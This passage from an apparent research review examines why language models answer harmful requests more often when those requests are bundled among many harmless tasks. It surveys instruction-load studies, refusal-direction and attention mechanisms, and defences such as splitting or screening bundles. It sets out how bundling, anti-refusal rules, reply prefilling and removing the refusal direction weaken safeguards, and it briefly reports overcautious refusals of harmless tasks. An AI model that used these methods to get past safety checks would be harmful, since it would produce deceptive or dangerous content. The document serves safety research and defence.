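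Retrieval loss is also far too small to explain the results Kim and colleagues reported for true bundles, where Llama 3.1's harmful completion rate ranged from 5% in one slot to 48% in another. If the model refused the same share of the questions it found in each slot, it would have to find questions about ten times as often in the 48% slot as in the 5% slot. It would then miss roughly nine in ten questions in the 5% slot, even though the prompt contained only seven questions.

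## Comparison with following many instructions at once

A model can find every item in a bundle and still handle the bundle badly because there are too many items. Researchers have measured this mostly with harmless instructions about how to write a text. If models follow such instructions less reliably as the instruction load (the number of instructions they must satisfy in one response) grows, they might also become less reliable at following the rule to refuse harmful requests.

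### Constraints, tasks and standing rules

Most tests of how well models follow many instructions at once use constraints, requirements that all apply to one piece of text. For example, a user might ask for a memo of under 200 words that has three headings, contains no commas and mentions the budget. Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet, since three headings leave fewer words for the rest of the memo.

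Each task on the office worker's list gets its own answer, so shortening the meeting notes doesn't make the spreadsheet formula harder to write.

"Decline harmful requests" is a standing rule. It covers every item in every prompt but requires action only when an item is harmful. The user usually hasn't written it. It may be in the system prompt, or the model may have learned the behaviour in training without seeing the rule in words. In the office worker's example, the model therefore has ten tasks from the list and a standing rule that requires it to decline only one of them.

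### The arithmetic of load

If a model follows each instruction 98% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all ten instructions in a prompt 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). With 50 instructions, the rate drops to 36%, because the model has more chances to fail even though each instruction is no harder to follow.

This kind of decline doesn't weaken refusal. A bundle with one harmful request gives the model one chance to wrongly answer it, however many harmless tasks come with it. A model that handles each request correctly 98% of the time would handle a whole list of ten correctly only 82% of the time, but it would still refuse the harmful request 98% of the time.

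Refusal would become less reliable if the rate at which a model follows each instruction fell as the number of instructions grew. Suppose a model follows an instruction 98% of the time when it appears alone and 90% of the time when it is one of ten. The model then follows all ten only 35% of the time. If refusal behaved the same way, failures to refuse would increase fivefold, from 2% to 10%. The rate per instruction is a better guide to refusal than the share of responses that satisfy every instruction, which many load tests emphasise.

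### Whether each instruction becomes harder to follow

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, kept the writing task the same and added one to ten compatible instructions, such as avoiding a certain word or using bullet points. A program checked whether each instruction was followed. According to Kutomanov's (2026) review of their results, *Instruction Capacity*, GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions given alone and 85% of those given ten at a time, and it followed all ten in only 21% of responses. At 94% per instruction, it would have followed all ten about 54% of the time, so each instruction became harder to follow.

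Harada and colleagues confirmed this by trying to predict how often six models would follow all ten instructions. When they multiplied the success rates for each instruction given alone, the predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average. The error fell to 2 points when they instead used each instruction's success rate measured with the other nine present.

An average across rules can also obscure a sharp drop in compliance with one of them. In a second test, the models wrote short programs under up to six style rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%. The share of programs that worked stayed roughly constant, so the models still did the main task while breaking the line-length rule more often.

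Three later experiments differ on whether each instruction becomes harder to follow as more are added. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested five open-weight models on two to ten instructions at once, and all of them followed each instruction less often as the number rose. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 kinds, and also found a clear fall. But *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no fall when one to three format constraints were spread over conversations with 14 models.

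| Study | Models | Number of instructions | Rate per instruction | Rate for following all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1 to 10 | 94% to 85% | 94% to 21% |
| Elder and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 2 to 10 | 88% to 66% | not given |
| Vasileva | Average of 15 | 1 to 8 | 71% to 41% | 71% to 6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Average of 14 | 1 to 3 | 33% to 38% | 33% to 13% |

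Vasileva fitted a simple formula to the average rate per constraint. With *k* constraints, it is 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1), so each extra constraint removes about 8% of what remains. This loss varied widely between models, from about 2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to about 28% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Some of that decline may reflect unfinished answers. Over the whole test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 22.4% on both individual constraints and complete sets, which suggests that its responses usually satisfied every constraint or none. This would happen if the model sometimes reached its output limit before giving a usable answer. Vasileva also found that the output limit affected the results, while asking models to plan first did not. A model that reaches its limit hasn't decided to ignore a rule, so this part of the decline is weak evidence about refusal.

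The flat rate in Xu and colleagues' test may also result from how they selected tasks. They kept a task only if a strong model satisfied all of its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. A set of three constraints is less likely to pass this filter if any of them is hard, so the constraints in the larger sets may have been easier on average. That could hide a real fall in the rate per constraint.

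Their other test is closer to judging harm because its requirements were about meaning, such as keeping a certain tone or staying within a stated area of knowledge. Each task had up to 20 requirements, and models met between 84% and 93% of them regardless of how many there were.

### Tests with hundreds of instructions

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. Each word counted as one instruction, and the score was the share of words that appeared. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68% of the 500.

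The scores declined in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then fell (threshold decay). GPT-4.1 declined steadily (linear decay). GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout fell quickly and then levelled off at a low score (exponential decay). GPT-4o included 94% of 10 words, 49% of 100 and 15% of 500.

At ten words, however, every model scored at least 92%, so even the weaker models of 2025 had little difficulty following ten instructions of this kind.

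Most of the errors at high loads were omissions. When Llama 4 Scout had 500 words to include, it left out about 35 for each one it used in the wrong form. Jaroslawicz and colleagues also measured whether the reports remained coherent, and most did. As in the programming test, most models still did the main task but dropped the requirements attached to it.

Current models can handle far more. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). It had to use a larger vocabulary because newer models were including all 500 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words when given about 750. GPT-5.5 dipped once at 4,000 words but still included 99% of the words at 5,000.

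In the rerun, refusals also became more common as the lists grew, even though the task was harmless. Claude Opus 4.7's provider returned more refusal errors for prompts with more words, apparently because a safety classifier reacted to certain combinations of words. Arize removed dangerous-sounding words from the vocabulary but still had to retry many prompts. GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote that a report with thousands of required words was impractical and stopped partway.

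The classifier had more text that could trigger a false alarm, and GPT-5.5's response was an objection to the size of the task, so neither response reflects a judgment by the model that the task was harmful. Either could raise the measured refusal rate in a very large bundle. The original test can't show whether this happened with the 2025 models, because Jaroslawicz and colleagues treated any response of fewer than 20 words as a refusal and retried it.

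### The order of instructions

Jaroslawicz and colleagues also looked for a primacy effect, a tendency to follow earlier instructions more reliably. They divided the error rate for the last third of the list by the error rate for the first third, so a ratio above 1 means the model made more errors on later words. The ratio was close to 1 in short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 words, and fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models in the longest lists.

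They interpret the fall as a shift to uniform failure once a model is overwhelmed. But part of the fall is arithmetic. A model that misses 80% of the words in the first third can't have a ratio above 1.25, because it can't miss more than 100% of those in the last third. A low ratio in a model that misses most of the words is therefore weak evidence that order has stopped mattering.

Order seems to matter little in lists the size of an ordinary bundle. Elder and colleagues checked each position in sets of up to ten instructions and found no consistent pattern across models, with instructions in the middle generally doing no worse than those at the ends. Vasileva shuffled the order of the constraints and found almost no correlation between position and success. In Xu and colleagues' conversations, models satisfied constraints from the opening message as often as those from just before the final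 response.

Two studies that Kutomanov reviews did find order effects. In *Order Matters* (2025), Zeng and colleagues rearranged the constraints in a prompt and found that models did best when the hardest came first. In a test with lists of required words, GPT-4 did better on early words and Llama 3 8B on late ones. Yet Llama 3 8B did worst at the end of the list when Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked it to find harmful sentences, so the position where a model does best can change with the task.

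Position had a far larger effect on harmful completions in Kim and colleagues' seven-question bundles than it had on results in the tests with ten or fewer harmless instructions. This suggests that the position of a harmful request matters for reasons other than the number of instructions the model has to follow at once.

### Instructions that do not share a text

A model given many instructions at once may miss some because it can handle only a limited number, or because the instructions constrain the same text and make each other harder to follow. That limit would also apply to separate tasks, but the tasks would mostly not interfere with each other.

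Elder and colleagues attribute part of the decline to "soft conflicts", pairs of instructions that are hard but possible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and not repeating any word. To measure these conflicts, they gave Llama 3.3 70B each pair on its own and counted the responses that broke at least one of the two instructions. They then summed these counts for all pairs in a set and divided by the number of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten.

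This rise comes from larger sets having more pairs, and doesn't show that the instructions conflicted more. The method counts each pair twice, once in each order, so a set of *n* instructions has *n*(*n* − 1) pairs. Dividing the sum of their failure rates by *n* gives *n* − 1 times the average failure rate for a pair. That average hardly changed, from 0.24 for sets of two (0.24 ÷ 1) to 0.23 for sets of ten (2.03 ÷ 9).

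The scores may not reflect conflict at all. When given two instructions, Llama 3.3 70B followed each one 88% of the time. If the instructions had no effect on each other, the model would break at least one of them 23% of the time (1 − 0.88²), almost exactly the measured rate. Elder and colleagues also found that sets with higher scores had lower success rates, but that would also happen if some sets contained individually harder instructions.

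Kutomanov designed a test in which the instructions can't conflict. The model receives a meaningless sequence of common nouns and a list of rules, such as replacing every "lake" with "stone". Each rule affects only its own word, and no replacement word triggers another rule. A program can determine the correct word for every position in the answer.

GPT-4o mini, the only model in the experiment, attempted 642,430 replacements across 2,958 prompts. It could follow about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements correct. When every word in the text needed replacing, that limit fell to 18 or 19. In the test with business reports, the same model included 94% of the words when asked for 10, but only 66% when asked for 50. The two tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the model seems to have handled more rules when they didn't all have to fit into one coherent text.

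These replacement rules resemble a refusal rule in that each requires action only when its trigger appears. But the trigger for a replacement rule is an exact word, while a refusal rule requires the model to judge whether a request is harmful.

*LIFT* (2026) comes closer to testing a bundle, because its constraints each apply to only part of a document. When the number of constraints per section stayed the same, adding constraints elsewhere in the document affected frontier models only mildly, but smaller models kept getting worse. If separate tasks work like separate sections, a strong model should handle each item in a ten-item bundle almost as well as it would alone.

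### Several questions in one prompt

Multi-problem prompting, which asks a model several unrelated questions at once, is the form of load most like a bundle of requests. Kim and colleagues' batch prompting is one version of it.

A model can answer many easy questions at once with almost no loss of accuracy. In McKinnon's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 26 questions correctly at each of seven text lengths, for a total of 182 correct answers. If those answers were independent, an error rate above about 2% per question would be unlikely. They weren't fully independent, because the questions repeated, but any loss of accuracy from answering them together was evidently small.

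Average accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change, as happened when Xie and Alanwar reshuffled batches of comments. Performance drops more on harder tasks, such as finding harmful sentences in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's longer lists or looking up a value after solving a mathematics problem in *RecaLLM*. The effect of adding questions therefore depends on their number, their difficulty and the model.

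This makes it harder to attribute the bundling results to a general loss of ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 can easily handle a dozen short questions, but it answered most of the harmful questions in bundles of that size.

### Whether refusal behaves like another instruction

Refusal can be treated as an instruction that a model may drop when it has many to follow. Models in that situation tend to do the main task and neglect the rules attached to it. In a bundle, the main task is to answer the items, and refusal is a rule about how to treat some of them. A model that dropped this rule would answer the harmful request, as the models in Kim and colleagues' experiment usually did. Dropping the rule is therefore more dangerous than skipping an item, which produces no harmful answer.

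Written instructions can also affect how a model handles harmful requests, as claude.ai's system prompt does with Claude Mythos 5.1. If a written rule supports some of a model's refusals, anything that makes the model neglect written rules could weaken those refusals.

Reasoning helps models both follow many instructions and notice harm. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 27B satisfied every format constraint in 22.3% of tasks without reasoning and 37.6% with it. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-oss-120b's rate from 12.7% to 23.1%. The smaller GPT-oss-20b overlooked implied harm much less often at high effort. Reasoning improves many abilities, so this parallel is only weak evidence that refusal and instruction following share a mechanism.

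Safety training prompts needn't contain any instruction to refuse, so the model learns to refuse in response to the harmful content itself. Because the rule to refuse isn't listed in the prompt, it can't get lost among the other instructions as a required word can.

Failing to refuse is also a different kind of mistake from breaking a formatting rule. A model has to keep count throughout a response to make it exactly 50 words long, whereas refusing requires it to recognise the harm and make one decision before it answers.

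Vasileva found that as constraints were added, compliance declined fastest for requirements that need continuous tracking, while a ban on a single word kept 89% of its original success rate with eight or more constraints. Kutomanov also describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which compliance with prohibitions hardly declined when models also had a demanding task to do. In Kim and colleagues' bundles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided harmful answers 34% of the time, compared with the roughly 89% expected if refusal had declined as little as compliance with the word ban.

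This comparison may make refusal look more reliable than it is, because recognising harm takes judgment and avoiding a word does not. *LIFT* reports that added constraints hurt weaker models' performance more when a judge had to assess them than when a program could check them. Those models could similarly get worse at recognising harm as requests are added.

The bundling effect also differs from instruction following in how it changes with the number of items. Llama 4 Scout included all the required words when given 10, but only 54% when given 50 and 27% when given 100. In Kim and colleagues' test, the bundling effect on Llama 3.1 was no larger with 90 questions than with 12. These results come from different models, but the contrast is large.

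The effect of the other questions' subject fits the analogy even less well. Phi-4 answered far fewer of the harmful questions when the same number of other questions were on a related subject. A limit on how many instructions a model can follow wouldn't produce that difference, but a refusal mechanism that responds to the content of the whole prompt might.

Kim and colleagues' bundles included rules that discouraged refusals, which complicates both sides of the argument. These rules would have pushed models that follow written instructions well toward answering the harmful question, which might be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The rules could also have led a model to answer even if it didn't have too many instructions to follow.

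Vasileva tested 15 models on pairs of constraints that no response could satisfy together, and all of them showed the same preferences. When a ban on digits conflicted with a demand for numbers, the models obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never met the demand. When a ban on a letter conflicted with a required word that contained it, they included the word 73% of the time and never obeyed the ban. Whether models obey a prohibition can therefore depend on what it conflicts with, and these results don't show whether they would follow a refusal rule over a conflicting instruction.

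### A test that could decide the question

An experimenter could compare refusal with following an arbitrary rule of the same form, such as a system prompt instruction to decline any request for a poem. The office worker's list would contain either the request for a poem or the request for the deceptive message, in the same slot and with the same nine harmless tasks. The experimenter would measure how often the model openly declined each one, alone and in bundles of 5, 10, 20 and 40 items, without any rules that discouraged refusals.

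If models treat refusal like any other instruction, they should decline both poems and the harmful request less often as the bundle grows, and the models with the largest drop in one should also have the largest drop in the other. If a model keeps declining poems but starts to write deceptive messages, the problem lies in how it recognises harm or how it learned to refuse. The opposite result would suggest that safety training makes refusal more reliable than following an ordinary instruction.

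The comparison should use the size of each drop in score rather than the scores themselves, because stronger models may do better at everything, which would make the scores correlate anyway. It also needs more models than Kim and colleagues tested. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.44 for 20 models.

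A correlation could still have some other cause, so the experimenter should also try a remedy that works for ordinary instructions. In Mittal's experiment, as Kutomanov describes it, repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%. The experimenter could repeat either the poem rule or a rule against harmful requests after the list of tasks. If the reminders restored both kinds of refusal by a similar amount, that would be good evidence that the model was neglecting a rule it could still apply. If they restored only the refusals of poems, the model probably either failed to recognise the harmful request or recognised it and answered anyway.

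## What happens inside the model

Tests of a model's replies can show that bundling weakens refusals, but not why. Three mechanisms are plausible. The harmful request may get too little of the model's attention, the decision to refuse may depend on a single point in the prompt, or safety training may have taught the model to refuse mainly at the start of a reply. Researchers have found evidence for all three, but most of it comes from single requests or from one harmful text surrounded by padding, so applying it to bundles is partly guesswork.

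The evidence also varies in strength. Some studies only measure whether activity inside a model correlates with refusal. Others change the activity to see whether the replies change too.

### Attention spread over more tokens

In each layer of a language model, components called attention heads score earlier tokens for relevance and carry information from them to later tokens. A calculation called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 100%, so each added token leaves less attention for the rest.

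Suppose a prompt has *h* harmful tokens and *b* other tokens, and a head scores each harmful token *s* points higher than each of the others. The harmful tokens' share of that head's attention is

*w* = *h*·*e*^*s* / (*h*·*e*^*s* + *b*)

The table shows the share for a request of 20 harmful tokens.

| Other tokens | Harmful tokens don't stand out (*s* = 0) | Harmful tokens stand out (*e*^*s* = 50) |
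|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 33% |

The loss of attention therefore depends on how strongly the harmful tokens stand out and how many other tokens there are. The 20 harmful tokens need no advantage to keep half of the attention against 20 other tokens, but they need an advantage of 4.6 points against 2,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derive the general rule that the advantage must grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find documents in very long prompts to this spreading of attention, and tests versions of softmax that adjust for length.

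An ordinary bundle is short enough that a conspicuous request should keep most of the attention. If the office worker's ten tasks have 100 tokens each and *e*^*s* is 50, the password request gets 85% of the attention. But if only five of its tokens reveal the deception, those five get 20%.

The formula is a simplification because a real attention head gives different tokens different scores, a model has many heads, and a token's share of attention isn't the same as its influence on the reply.

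In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed one harmful text among Wikipedia passages and measured how much attention six guard models gave it as the total length increased from 256 words to 32,768. The harmful text's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. Equal attention to every word would have reduced it by a factor of about 128, so the harmful text must have stood out strongly. The experiment tested the effect of padding, and the models had to flag the harm, not refuse a request.

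Guard models that gave the harmful text less attention also caught it less often, even after Chen and colleagues controlled for length. They then multiplied by eight the attention that a small set of heads gave to the harmful text, which raised the detection rate by 6.4 percentage points. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, so attention is part of the cause. However, hiding everything except the harmful text raised detection much more, from 47.8% to 70.2%, so either other heads matter too or the padding also interferes in some other way.

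The content of the other tokens can matter more than their number. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gave small models the harmless task of finding a four-digit code in a long prompt. Qwen2.5 1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time when the surrounding text was neutral, even in prompts of 32,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the code was surrounded by similar statements about codes.

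Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same thing. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens that had similar statements but no contradictions, five models were right at least 97% of the time. Attention to the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how well the models did, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu didn't experimentally change attention, so this is a correlation.

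The finding about neutral text fits the tests that hid harmful requests in books, where most models kept refusing at 64,000 tokens. How it applies to bundles is less clear. The office worker's other nine tasks don't contradict the password request, so they shouldn't make it harder for the model to find. But they may still make a refusal less likely, because each harmless task gives the model a reason to answer.

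### A refusal signal measured at one position

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in each of 13 open-weight models. They defined the refusal direction as the difference between the two averages:

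*r* = average activations for harmful instructions − average activations for harmless instructions

The further a prompt's activations extend along *r*, the stronger its refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues calculated versions of *r* in every layer, at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, and kept the version that best controlled refusals. The last of these tokens is also the final token of the prompt.

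When *r* was removed from their activations, models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. Adding *r* made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

These experiments are strong evidence that the direction affects refusal, but they don't show that one position determines whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues measured *r* at one position but removed or added it at every token. They also tested only single requests.

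Later studies have mostly kept the same measuring point. *COSMIC* (2025) searches the last five formatting tokens, because they carry little of the prompt's subject matter and come just before the model writes its first word. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the last token of single-turn prompts.

When a prompt bundles ten tasks, a measurement at the end of the prompt gives one refusal signal for all of them. A strong signal would favour refusing every task, and a weak one would favour answering them all. To decline only the seventh task, the model would probably have to produce the signal again when it reaches that answer, perhaps more than a thousand tokens later.

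Some evidence suggests that the end of the prompt is a bottleneck. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied activations at the formatting token where four models commit to a reply, and found that they varied along the equivalent of only 9 to 15 independent dimensions. At ordinary words, the figure was more than 33 in three of the models. Such a narrow space might have room for a decision to refuse but not for a record of which task to refuse. This is speculative, because activations might vary along more dimensions in prompts that contain many tasks.

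### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can also represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signs of this by comparing activations at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for harmful instructions grouped together whether or not the model refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, activations grouped by whether the model refused.

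That grouping is a correlation, but Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations directly. They gave models harmless instructions and asked whether each one could cause harm. Pushing the activations along a harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction could make the models refuse harmless instructions, but it generally didn't change their answer about harm. A model might therefore represent the office worker's seventh task as harmful and still write the deceptive message.

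Harm measurements taken at the end of an instruction call for some caution. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the instruction's last token explained the readings along the harm direction. The problem could be worse in a bundle, where the user's last token usually belongs to a harmless task. The objection is weaker for the steering experiments, because those changed the models' judgments.

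*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also measured models while they were writing. When safeguards had failed, a harm signal still appeared in the first 32 tokens of the models' replies, sometimes even when it had not appeared in the prompt. The refusal signal often returned as well, but too late to stop the answer. In a bundle, the equivalent would be a model that detected the deception only after it had started writing the message.

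These measurements are also correlations. Chua and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to activate both signals together, which cut successful attacks to less than a quarter of their previous rate. This is an intervention, but the training also included written refusals, so the link between the two signals may not explain the whole reduction.

To study what triggers refusal, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3 7B's activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping a broad set of moral features reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgments but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Refusal seemed to depend on a narrower cue for harm. If so, a harmful task described in ordinary office language might not trigger a refusal even if the model represented it as wrong.

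That result doesn't apply to every model, and the gap in OLMo-3 was statistically uncertain. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar swap had about as much effect on refusal (85%) as on moral judgment (79%).

### Losing the signal before the answer

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason in writing before they answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it throughout the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. It dropped little or not at all in better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking.

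The high scores during the reasoning may not reflect an intention to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the classifier on refusals of harmful requests and on answers to ordinary ones, so it may have partly learned to detect harmful subjects. The pattern would then resemble the gap Zhao and colleagues found, where the model detects the harm but does not act on it.

The intervention is more convincing because it changed the models' output. Disabling the 3% of attention heads that most suppressed the refusal signal brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made refusals more common. By contrast, GPT-oss-20b detected implied harm more often when it reasoned for longer, so the effect of reasoning evidently depends on how developers trained the model.

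Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found the loss at a different point. They compared each of three reasoning models, all of which Yin and colleagues had also tested, with an ordinary chat model from the same family. The reasoning models' refusal signal dropped at the first token they generated.

Yang and colleagues changed how the reasoning began. Starting it with a single safety-related word cut harmful replies from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Adding the refusal direction at that point had a similar effect. The start of the reasoning clearly matters, but the size of the drop was a poor guide to how dangerous a model was. Relative to its chat counterpart, the 8-billion-parameter model had by far the larger drop, yet it gave fewer harmful replies.

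The two studies measured refusal differently, so both could be right. In both, the signal fell where the model switched from one kind of text to another, either from the prompt to the reasoning or from the reasoning to the answer. The signal might also weaken at the smaller switch before each new answer in a reply to ten tasks, but neither study tested a prompt with several requests.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) also reports that long harmless reasoning can weaken the refusal signal.

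### Refusals at the start of a reply

A bundle can also require the model to refuse partway through a reply, which is unusual in safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

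Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with the base models they came from, using the same harmful answers. For each token, they calculated the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' next-token predictions differ. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had done little to change how the models would continue a harmful answer that had already begun.

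The researchers also changed how replies began. Without safety training, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its reply with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by getting the model to start one. Depending on the opening words also made the safety-trained models vulnerable, since they often continued harmful answers once the first few tokens were in place.

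*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training might work this way. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it tends to continue as it began. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so it learns little from the later tokens.

Their proof assumes that after some point the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − *ε*. During training, the later tokens then affect those predictions by at most *C*√(2*ε*), where *C* is a constant. If *ε* is 0.01, the limit is 0.14*C*, which is small. In two Llama models, Lyu and colleagues found that the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, which supports the general idea, but only to around 0.5. With *ε* = 0.5 the limit is *C* itself, so the proof no longer shows that later tokens matter less.

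Later work supports the importance of early tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal token usually comes within the first 20 tokens of a reply. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in a whole reply over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. In these models, the tokens fixed in the earliest rounds have the most influence on safety. So both the order in which a model produces tokens and their place in the text seem to matter.

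For this reason, a model could be less likely to refuse the seventh request in a list. If each answer takes 200 tokens, the model starts the seventh after 1,200 tokens of helpful text, far beyond the point where refusals usually begin. Its reply so far is a series of completed tasks, so the most consistent continuation is another one. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested it on bundled requests. Training models on refusals that begin partway through a response might reduce the problem.

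A model may be more likely to refuse at the start of the seventh answer than in the middle of a harmful one. A new number or heading begins a new answer, and the next words are harder to predict there than in the middle of a sentence. Models that reason first may also identify the password request before they write any answers, though they would then have to act on that judgment six answers later.

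### What each mechanism predicts for a bundle

The mechanisms predict different effects of the number of requests, the slot of the harmful one and the length of the prompt.

| Mechanism | More requests | A different slot | More padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention spread too thin | Weaker refusal | No effect unless position changes the attention scores | Weaker refusal, especially if the padding competes for attention |
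| One refusal signal at the end of the prompt | Weaker or less selective refusal | Possibly stronger refusal near the end | No direct effect |
| Refusal learned at the start of a reply | Weaker refusal if the harmful item is less likely to come first | Strongest refusal for the first item answered | No direct effect |

Kim and colleagues' results with true bundles provide a partial test of this explanation. Adding a few harmless questions greatly increased harmful completions, but on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, going from 12 questions to 90 had no further effect. Attention alone explains this only if the harmful question draws little more attention than each harmless one. If all the questions are equally long and *e*^*s* is 50, the harmful one's share of attention falls from 100% on its own to 82% in a bundle of 12 and 36% in a bundle of 90, so most of the increase in harmful completions should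 have come between 12 and 90 questions.

Refusals learned at the start of a reply could produce the observed shape more easily. Suppose a model answers a harmful question 2% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time in any other position. If the position is random, the average rate is 31% with two questions, 48% with five, 55% with 12 and 59% with 90. These rates are invented, but they show how an effect of a question's position can look like an effect of the number of questions. The last increase, of only four points, would be easy to miss in a test of 100 harmful questions.

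This mechanism would also help explain why Llama 3.1's harmful completion rate depended so much on the slot. If it is correct and the model answers in order, the rate should be lowest in the first slot. But the rules against refusals in Kim and colleagues' prompts complicate the comparison, because they could have discouraged the usual refusal openings in every slot.

More than one mechanism probably affects whether models refuse bundled requests. The start-of-reply mechanism can't explain why models answered fewer of the harmful questions when the other questions were on a related subject. A refusal signal that draws on the whole prompt fits this result better, since related questions could strengthen it. The attention account fits less well, because related questions should compete with the harmful one for attention at least as much as unrelated ones do.

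Llama 3.1 8B would suit a direct test because Kim and colleagues measured its bundling effect and Chua and colleagues measured its harm and refusal signals. A researcher could record both signals at the end of the prompt and again just before each answer. If the harm signal was strong before the seventh answer but the refusal signal was weak, the researcher could add the refusal direction at that point only. If the model then declined the seventh task and completed the other nine, this would show that the weak refusal signal was the problem and that the model could still refuse in the middle of a reply.

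## Checking each request separately when the model is in use

A developer can work around the bundling effect without knowing what causes it. Software can split the office worker's list into ten prompts, send each one to the model separately, and put the answers back in order. The model then receives the password request on its own and should refuse it as often as it would if the office worker had sent nothing else.

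Splitting bundles into separate prompts would be a large improvement for some models. The six models Kim and colleagues tested answered almost none of the harmful questions sent alone but more than half of those in bundles, although rules that discouraged refusals account for part of the gap. Splitting also means that refusing one request doesn't block the others. Even a filter that can only pass or block a whole prompt would block one request instead of a bundle of ten.

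Splitting can't improve on how the model handles each request alone, though. A model that writes the deceptive message 20% of the time when that is the only request will still write it 20% of the time after splitting.

### What splitting costs

Splitting a bundle into separate prompts gives up the token savings of batch prompting, because each prompt must repeat the shared instructions. If ten 100-token tasks share 1,000 tokens of instructions, one bundled prompt contains 2,000 tokens, while ten separate prompts contain 11,000 in total.

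Tasks can also depend on each other. If the fourth task is to turn the shortened meeting notes into an email, the model needs the shortened notes. The software could copy them into the fourth prompt, but it would first have to work out which tasks depend on each other. Each prompt also becomes more like the original bundle as the software copies more into it.

A more serious problem is harm that appears only when the model reads several items together. A volume calculation looks harmless until another item reveals that it is for a bomb, and a model that receives the two separately can't connect them. Guard models have the same difficulty. *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on one of them, says a guard should recognise deceptive intent that emerges gradually over a long text, which is hard when the guard sees only one piece at a time.

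However, many models miss such connections even when they see everything. When the 15 models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* had to infer a harmful purpose, their average safety ratios were 52% to 60% even with no book text added. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 7% to 9%, so splitting the requests would remove very little protection of this kind. GPT-5.2 scored 76% to 92%, so it could lose more.

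A developer can keep the context by splitting the bundle only for screening. A guard model checks each item, the software removes any flagged items, and the main model answers the rest together. OpenAI's Moderation API, an online guard model, is free and accepts a list of texts in a single call, so screening ten items needn't be slow or expensive.

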